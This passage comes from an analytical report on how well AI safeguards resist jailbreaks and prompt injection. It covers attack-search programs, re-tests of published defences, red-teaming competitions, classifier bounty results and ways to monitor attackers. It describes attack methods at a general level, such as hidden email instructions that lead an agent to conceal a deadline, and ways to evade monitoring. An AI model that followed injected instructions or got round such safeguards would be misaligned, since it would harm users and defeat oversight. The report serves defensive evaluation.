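The percentages compare the programs at an equal or smaller amount of computation, while the technique counts for the two trained programs come from longer runs. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search, but more than 99 per cent of its successes used the same technique. A developer who saw only those results would know that the model was weak but would learn little about the other techniques that worked against it.

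AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it searches the same list that Damianakis and Psounis use for scoring. To limit the bias, they had another model label every successful attack without knowing which program wrote it. They also compared equal numbers of successes, 98 from each program, which narrowed AutoPI's lead to 22.9 techniques against PIMiner's 20.4. On a measure of variety that does not use the list, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI across all scenarios, but AutoPI led on the scenarios that a simple fixed attack had not broken.

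Although AutoPI went through the list, three techniques on it worked only for the other programs. One reason may be that AutoPI stopped at its first success in each scenario, so it never tried some of the later techniques there. It also used one sub-technique at a time, whereas the typical attack in an earlier collection combined three techniques. The 132 sub-techniques can form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 groups of three, and the list will grow as researchers discover new ones.

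A test can also include a technique without finding every attack that the technique makes possible. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios, but in only 36 per cent when the attacker concentrated on one technique.

Technique coverage is also limited as evidence of safety because it counts only attacks that work. If a model resisted every attack, a careful tester and a careless one would both report zero coverage. To show how thorough their search was, testers must also report which techniques failed and how many times they tried each one.

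### Training on too few kinds of attack

Developers often train a model on the attacks that testers find, so gaps in testing can become gaps in the model's defences. As evidence, Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which training on a narrow set of attacks raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. The figures come from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where the full results are more mixed.

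He and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on a standard set of attacks plus new ones from an attacking model. The new attacks clustered around two templates. After the training, the success rate of one family of unseen attacks rose by five percentage points, the figure that Damianakis and Psounis cite. But the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3 to 19.6 per cent, and that of an adaptive attack from 57.5 to 40 per cent.

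The training therefore made the model safer against most of the attacks that He and colleagues tried, but possibly more vulnerable to one family. The rise of five percentage points could be partly chance. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, so even if they used this family on all of them, the rise would be only 21 cases.

In a further experiment, they rewarded the attacking model for finding new strategies. Another unseen family's success rate fell from 50 to 20 per cent during that run, but rose from 20 to 25 per cent in a run without the reward. This gives some support to training on varied attacks, but the reward's effect is hard to judge because the two runs started far apart and ended close together.

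*ToolHazard* (2026) gives evidence that training on a narrower set of attacks can sometimes be enough. A model trained on three of six attack strategies resisted the other three nearly as well as a model trained on all six. However, all six came from the researchers' own list, and the researchers had not yet tried attacks from real use.

### Image defences that failed a second test

Re-tests of published defences give more direct evidence of how reliable a passed test is. A developer proposes a defence, attacks it, and reports that it withstood the attacks. Other researchers then try their own adaptive attacks on it.

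Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten recent detectors, programs meant to recognise adversarial examples and reject them, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). An attack succeeded if the classifier got the picture wrong and the detector let it through. All ten detectors failed against an attacker who knew how they worked, although one forced the attacker to make larger changes to the picture.

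Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner chose their targets more systematically in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that were claimed to withstand a white-box attacker but had no mathematical proof. To succeed, an attack had to stay within the limits set in the defence's paper and push accuracy below the level reported there.

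Seven of the nine defences had disrupted the gradients that standard attacks follow without removing the adversarial examples, so the tests had missed errors that were still there. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples, and they broadly held up. One of them still labelled about 47 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels.

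By 2020, many developers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 such defences from leading conferences. They counted a defence as broken if they could push its accuracy well below the reported figure, and they broke all 13. The developers had known to adapt their attacks, but had not adapted them well enough.

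A broader study from the same year, described in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), produced less dramatic results. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran a standard set of four attacks on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Overestimates of that size are serious, but a defence can lose 10 points and still be useful.

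Talluri also describes a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging kind of attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing. A defence can therefore pass a strong test against one kind of attack and still fail badly against another.

### Language-model defences

The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They chose defences that take different approaches, including changing the prompt and training the model on known attacks. They measured the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker got what they wanted. That could mean getting the model to answer a harmful request or, for one defence, to output a chosen word instead of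 the correct answer.

According to Damianakis and Psounis, attacks in the re-test succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the defences' developers had originally reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues found that the kinds of attack that worked on undefended models also worked against defences that only change the prompt. Damianakis and Psounis also mention a 2025 study of eight defences for AI agents, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each defence.

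In 2026, He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven prompt-injection defences, taking the most successful attack of each type for each defence. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Some of the difference may come from the choice of cases. The team ran the fixed attacks on all 420 cases but, to save computing power, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable.

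### What a broken defence proves

A re-test that breaks a defence shows that passing the developer's test was weak evidence of the defence's strength. In Kaur's terms, a weak defence was almost as likely as a strong one to pass that test.

The re-tests do not show that every defence fails. Tramèr's group chose its targets partly for what the cases could teach. Athalye's group tested every defence that met its conditions, so its result of seven out of nine is a better guide to how often published defences of the time were weaker than claimed, though it covers only one conference in one year. A failed attempt to break a defence is probably also harder to publish than a successful one, which would make defences look weaker in the published record than they are.

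A re-test is itself a test, so better initial testing could have found the attacks it finds. Researchers who fail to break a defence can be no more certain that no attack remains than its developers were.

### Attacks found by AI

AI systems now do a growing share of this work. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues in which AI agents tried to break published image defences. The best agent succeeded on 75 per cent of simplified exercises, but on only 13 per cent of tasks with the original research code. A stronger language model succeeded on 54 per cent of the exercises and 21 per cent of the tasks with original code. These results are too old to show what current models can do, but they show that agents can do much worse on real code than their success on simplified exercises suggests.

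An automated attacker can also make a target look safer than it is. *PISmith* (2026) describes a model trained to write prompt injections. With more varied training material, this attacker became more successful against both a defended open model and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, so its earlier failures were partly due to its narrow training.

According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI built an attacking model, GPT-Red, whose attacks it used to train GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection. It also used GPT-Red to measure progress. Such training fixes known weaknesses efficiently, but a low success rate for GPT-Red is weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 resists other attackers, because GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist the methods GPT-Red uses most. OpenAI partly addressed this concern by also measuring performance on attacks outside the training distribution. Damianakis and Psounis report that GPT-Red settled on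 a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defending model.

### Defences that have held up

Some newer models are much harder to attack. Damianakis and Psounis tested AutoPI and three rival programs on Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, in up to 97 scenarios. AutoPI had as many as 601 attempts per scenario, but no program succeeded in more than six scenarios. A fixed attack supplied with the benchmark had already succeeded in four. All the attack programs used small or medium-sized open models, so a stronger attacker might have done better.

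Another approach is to limit what an agent can do after it reads a hostile instruction. A system called CaMeL plans the agent's actions before the agent sees untrusted material, so the material cannot change the plan. Damianakis and Psounis note that rewording an injection does not test such a design.

The researchers also tested three other systems that restrict the agent from outside: Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. In 351 scenarios where AutoPI had beaten the unprotected model, they replayed a successful attack with each system in place. The attack worked again in 7.7 per cent of scenarios with Progent, 2.6 per cent with DRIFT and 8.3 per cent with ROPE. AutoPI did not adapt to the defences, so a determined attacker could probably do better, but in earlier research a different, adaptive attacker also succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time against each system. With these defences in place,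 the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by 18 to 32 percentage points.

He and colleagues propose a defence called RETA, which trains the agent to check that each action follows from the user's request. It kept the success rate of each of their six adaptive attacks below 10 per cent, with averages of 2.92 and 3.75 per cent on two models. These are good results, but someone else needs to re-test RETA because He and colleagues tested their own defence, as did the developers of the 13 defences Tramèr examined.

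### Attackers with less access and less money

Developers can object that these studies give the attacker unrealistic advantages. Many of the image studies assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model. AutoPI has no access to its target's internals, but it receives the user's request and the result of every attempt, and it can try hundreds of times. A criminal who hides an instruction on a web page may not know what the user requested or whether the attack worked, and each failure could alert the defender. Damianakis and Psounis accept that their figures favour the attacker and do not estimate the risk in real use.

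This is a good reason not to treat a 90 per cent success rate in a laboratory as a 90 per cent chance of being hacked. A provider could legitimately consider this when judging residual risk under the AI Act. A limit on the number of attempts, or a monitor that spots repeated failures, may protect a system whose model is easy to fool.

The objection is weaker where attackers can practise in private. They can download an open model, or buy access to the same commercial product and attack their own account, then use only the attacks that worked. This practice does not have to be expensive. AutoPI's full search of AgentDojo made 305,400 attempts on Qwen3.6-35B and took about 96 GPU-hours, which would cost about $190 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

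## The record of red-teaming campaigns and deployed systems

AutoPI searched a list of techniques that its makers had compiled. Public competitions and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for working attacks, have no such list and can involve far more people than a company's own red team. Some systems have also been through two large searches in succession, so we can check what the first one missed.

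### Two competitions on AI agents

In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a month-long competition with $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models. In one scenario, a shopping agent had access to its user's age, which was 14, and participants had to make it buy a gun. Across the competition, more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Every model repeatedly committed every type of violation the organisers had targeted.

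The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attack per target, the models broke their rules on 20 to 60 per cent of targets. With ten attacks per target, most models broke their rules on nearly all targets.

In a later competition with a harder task, participants had to hide an instruction in an email, file or web page, get the agent to carry it out and, in nearly every scenario, keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5 per cent of attempts succeeding, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 0.5 per cent.

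Attackers beat Opus 4.5, the best model, in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. They found no successful attack in the other 24, but they made only about 12,000 attempts against the model in total, or around 320 per scenario. Even if those attempts had been independent, by the rule of three the true success rate in a scenario with no successes could still be nearly 1 per cent.

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, rather than levelling off as it should have if participants had been running out of attacks. This shows that attackers could keep succeeding, but not that they kept discovering new kinds of attack, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. An old attack with one word changed counted as a new success. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks telling the agent that it was inside a simulation, and together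 these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Attacks that worked on strong models often worked on weak ones too. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44 and 81 per cent of them succeeded on each of the other models. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who tried only attacks collected from weak models could easily have concluded that Opus 4.5 was secure.

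The rates overstate the danger to an ordinary user in one respect, because participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, while a criminal would usually have to guess. But participants had only one turn to fool the agent, and some real attackers can respond to what it does.

### One defence through several searches

Anthropic has published a longer record for one type of defence. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen a chatbot's prompts and answers, blocking those that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all or nearly all of a list of forbidden questions.

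In the first search, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 183 of them took part over two months, and none got answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak. The paper estimates that they spent about 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent interval: 3,242 to 7,417). One participant seemed to have succeeded, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues do not count this against the classifier, though a real attacker could have used the same fault.

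The company then opened a demonstration to the public in February 2025, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, so a test that stopped then would have recorded no one passing all eight. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The two searches tested different versions of the system. The first version had refused too many harmless requests, and Anthropic had reworked it by the time of the demonstration, so the public may have faced an easier target. Participants in the demonstration also learned automatically whether an answer was detailed enough, which a would-be poisoner could find out only by trying the recipe. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have repaired them.

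*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four systems, including one of the type in the original paper. It classes a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Attempts in the bounty programme | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
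| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Final version for commercial use | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The final version underwent about 1,736 hours of testing, and its one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. The apparent steady progress rests on small numbers. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Participants also build on their earlier tries, so the attempts were not independent, and chance could explain more of the difference than this calculation suggests.

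The last column shows no universal jailbreak for the third version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in the programme had found none in more than half a million attempts.

Jailbreaks sometimes make a model's answers worse. Some participants got past the first version of the defence by scattering a request through a long text and asking for a disguised answer. Two attacks of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other. A defence that forces attackers into such methods may therefore reduce the harm from jailbreaks it fails to stop. However, the wide gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

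### Minutes, hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards on companies' AI models before and after release. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in an early round of tests, four models gave harmful answers in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when researchers repeated basic attacks five times.

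The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has reported testing, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. However, the work involved had grown. An expert needed about ten minutes to get answers about biological weapons from one system, but more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to get them from another released six months later.

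That comparison covers the most heavily defended topic on two systems from leading developers. Other topics were often much easier to jailbreak, and simple jailbreaks that anyone could look up still worked on some recent systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, jailbreaking the latest models takes from about 30 minutes for some companies to about five hours for others. The talk also explains how a model can look robust in its system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, and then embarrass the company on social media within days. This can happen when the developer has concentrated its defences on weapons and users ask for something else.

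More recent results do not clearly continue the trend. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Hacking and biology have different safeguards, so the drop from seven hours to six does not show that defences got worse.

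For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that combines known jailbreaking techniques, ran several hundred thousand prompts on four models, and estimated how much money an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. They defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

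The researchers estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

All four models faced the same attacks, so the difference between $58 and $14,000 is good evidence of their relative strength. The higher figure is less useful as a measure of absolute security because it applies to an attacker who makes little effort to adapt. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's researchers also left some attacks out of the test and write that a good result does not certify that a model is safe.

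### A bypass that took a model off the market

Anthropic sells two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public one, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos has looser ones for vetted customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), red teams from the company, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch and found no universal jailbreak.

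On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The company could comply only by switching both off for everyone. The order gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had an obvious interest in playing the technique down. After reviewing a demonstration, it said the technique had uncovered only a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without any bypass.

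Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on 1 July, after the US Commerce Department lifted the restrictions. By then Fable had a new classifier. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it succeeded against the reported technique over 99 per cent of the time.

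The repair was fast, taking less than three weeks, but the fraction of a per cent of attacks that still succeed matters if an attacker can retry. If one attempt in 100 still worked, 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. To stop the attacker before then, the company would have to notice the failed attempts.

If Anthropic's account is right, the original test result was accurate, because testers had looked for a universal jailbreak and the demonstration used a narrower technique. The government still considered that technique serious enough to take the model off the market. A test can therefore find no attacks of the kind it was designed to find, while another kind remains that the authorities will not accept.

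The result for its successor, Fable 5.1, was worded similarly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which does not rule out less severe ones. Anthropic also gave the classifiers a wider safety margin, so they block some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones. A wider margin can stop attacks that no tester has thought of, but it also hinders people doing legitimate cybersecurity work.

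### Missed attacks and rising costs

One could read this record as a failure of testing. Attacks on both Anthropic's classifiers and Fable 5 turned up after searches had found none, and re-tests of published defences have had similar results.

A more hopeful reading is that testing makes attacks take longer to find. After companies fixed what testers found, an expert who had needed ten minutes to find an attack needed a working day. On this view, a developer does not have to find every attack, just as a bank does not need a vault that nobody could open.

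The two readings are compatible, since the first is about whether attacks remain and the second is about how hard they are to find. But the second depends on what was timed. It took seven hours to invent a jailbreak and ten minutes to find and apply one that was already public. Once somebody publishes the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker may also need only ten minutes, until the developer blocks it. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak protects a system for long only if successful attackers keep quiet or the developer reacts quickly.

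Automation further weakens the comparison with a vault. Expert time is scarce, but a program that finds jailbreaks can run continuously, and attackers can use it too. FAR.AI assumed an automated search in its dollar estimates, so they partly account for this. The estimates suggest that in July 2026, two of the four models were expensive to break with known techniques and two were cheap.

The evidence that attacks are getting harder is good for a few systems and a few topics, above all biological weapons, but much weaker for AI systems in general. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, with capability explaining only about 10 per cent of the differences between models. Stronger safeguards seem to come mainly from the money and effort that a developer puts into them, so buyers cannot assume that a newer, more capable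 model will be harder to attack.

### What the records leave out

Records from deployed systems contain only the attacks that somebody noticed, and how many go unnoticed depends largely on the kind of system. A spam message that gets past the filter reaches a person who can report it, and a fraudulent payment usually appears on the customer's statement eventually. But malware that quietly copies files may never be discovered, and a chatbot user who obtains instructions the model should have refused to give has good reason not to report it.

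The phishing-page detector study mentioned earlier has the same limitation. It covered only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, so it left out any that had fooled the detector completely. It shows that criminals use evasion against commercial classifiers, but nobody could use it to estimate how often they succeed.

Prompt injection can be just as hard to see. In one scenario from the 2026 competition, an agent reads a hostile email, then marks a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and gives its user a cheerful summary that omits the deadline. A user who missed the deadline would probably blame something other than the attack. The agent's full log would contain the evidence, but few people read such logs.

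A low number of known incidents could mean that the defences work, that few attackers have tried, or that many have succeeded unnoticed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions that people have already used AI models to help plan terrorist attacks and design explosive devices, but it gives neither the number of cases nor the share that required getting past a safeguard. Without those figures, no one can work out how much harm jailbreaks have caused.

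Companies also decide which results to publish and which definitions to use. "No universal jailbreak", "no critical severity jailbreak" and "one high-risk vulnerability" are three different standards, and readers cannot convert one into another. Some of the secrecy is justified. The UK institute does not publish details of its most dangerous tests, and the competition organisers gave the full set of attacks only to the British and American institutes. But outsiders then have to accept the summary, and a company could leave out an embarrassing finding.

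### Running a system that people can still break

Developers who accept that testing will miss some attacks can plan for the ones that get through. NIST recommended this kind of planning after Vassilev's theorem, and the companies with the strongest results already follow much of its advice.

Testing has to continue after launch because old attacks stop being informative. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not been in the competition, 16 per cent worked, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower rate is encouraging, but no participant had tried to beat the newer model. The organisers plan to repeat the competition every three months with new scenarios and current models.

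Monitoring can catch attackers because they usually fail many times before they succeed. Suppose it takes 2,000 prompts to find a jailbreak, half of them set off an alarm, and staff investigate any account with 20 alarms. An attacker with one account would trigger an investigation after about 40 prompts. To avoid this, the attacker would have to spread the prompts over more than 50 accounts or practise somewhere else.

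Monitoring also has to use little enough compute to run on everything. In the final version of Anthropic's classifiers, a very small program checks every conversation and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, which can refuse requests. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the classifiers only recorded what they would have blocked. The system would have refused 0.05 per cent of requests, compared with 0.38 per cent for the version in the original paper.

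Developers can also limit who gets the least restricted model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how organisations doing research in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for access to Mythos. The public version can then refuse more, because those with a real need can apply for Mythos instead. But an attacker could try to get around the vetting by posing as a legitimate customer or stealing a customer's account.

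A safety case ties such measures together. It is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have long had to write them. For a chatbot and biological weapons, it might run as follows:

1. A novice would need reliable, detailed help with many separate steps to make a weapon.
2. Only a universal jailbreak would provide that help.
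3. Finding one takes so many attempts that monitoring will probably catch the attacker first.
4. If a jailbreak becomes public, the developer can block it before anyone completes the weapon.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks for roughly the reasons given in the first two steps. None of the four steps requires testers to have found every attack. Red teams can gather evidence for the third, and a developer can rehearse the fourth. But an expert who needs help with only one part of a task could do without a universal jailbreak, and prompting a model cannot establish how much help a novice needs. The argument also has to be rewritten for each kind of harm. It would not work for cyberattacks if a single answer revealed a flaw that the attacker could use immediately.

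In the published results, attackers took longer to find jailbreaks, a smaller share of their attempts succeeded, and there were fewer needless refusals. These results give reason to expect less harm, but none of the campaigns compared actual harm with and without the safeguards. That comparison would be difficult for attacks with weapons, which are rare, but might be possible for common crimes such as fraud.

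Attackers can also switch to another model. Someone who fails with a model that costs $14,000 to break may succeed with one that costs $58, so careful testing by one company may mostly move misuse to another company's product. Models that anyone can download are a bigger gap, because users can turn off monitoring and cheaply train away refusals, and the developer cannot repair copies already on other people's computers.

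The UK AI Security Institute therefore claims only that safeguards give defenders time. If the most capable models are hard to misuse, defenders can prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available. The institute calls this period an adaptation buffer. Its trends report cited estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones, which gives a rough idea of how long the buffer might have lasted at that time.
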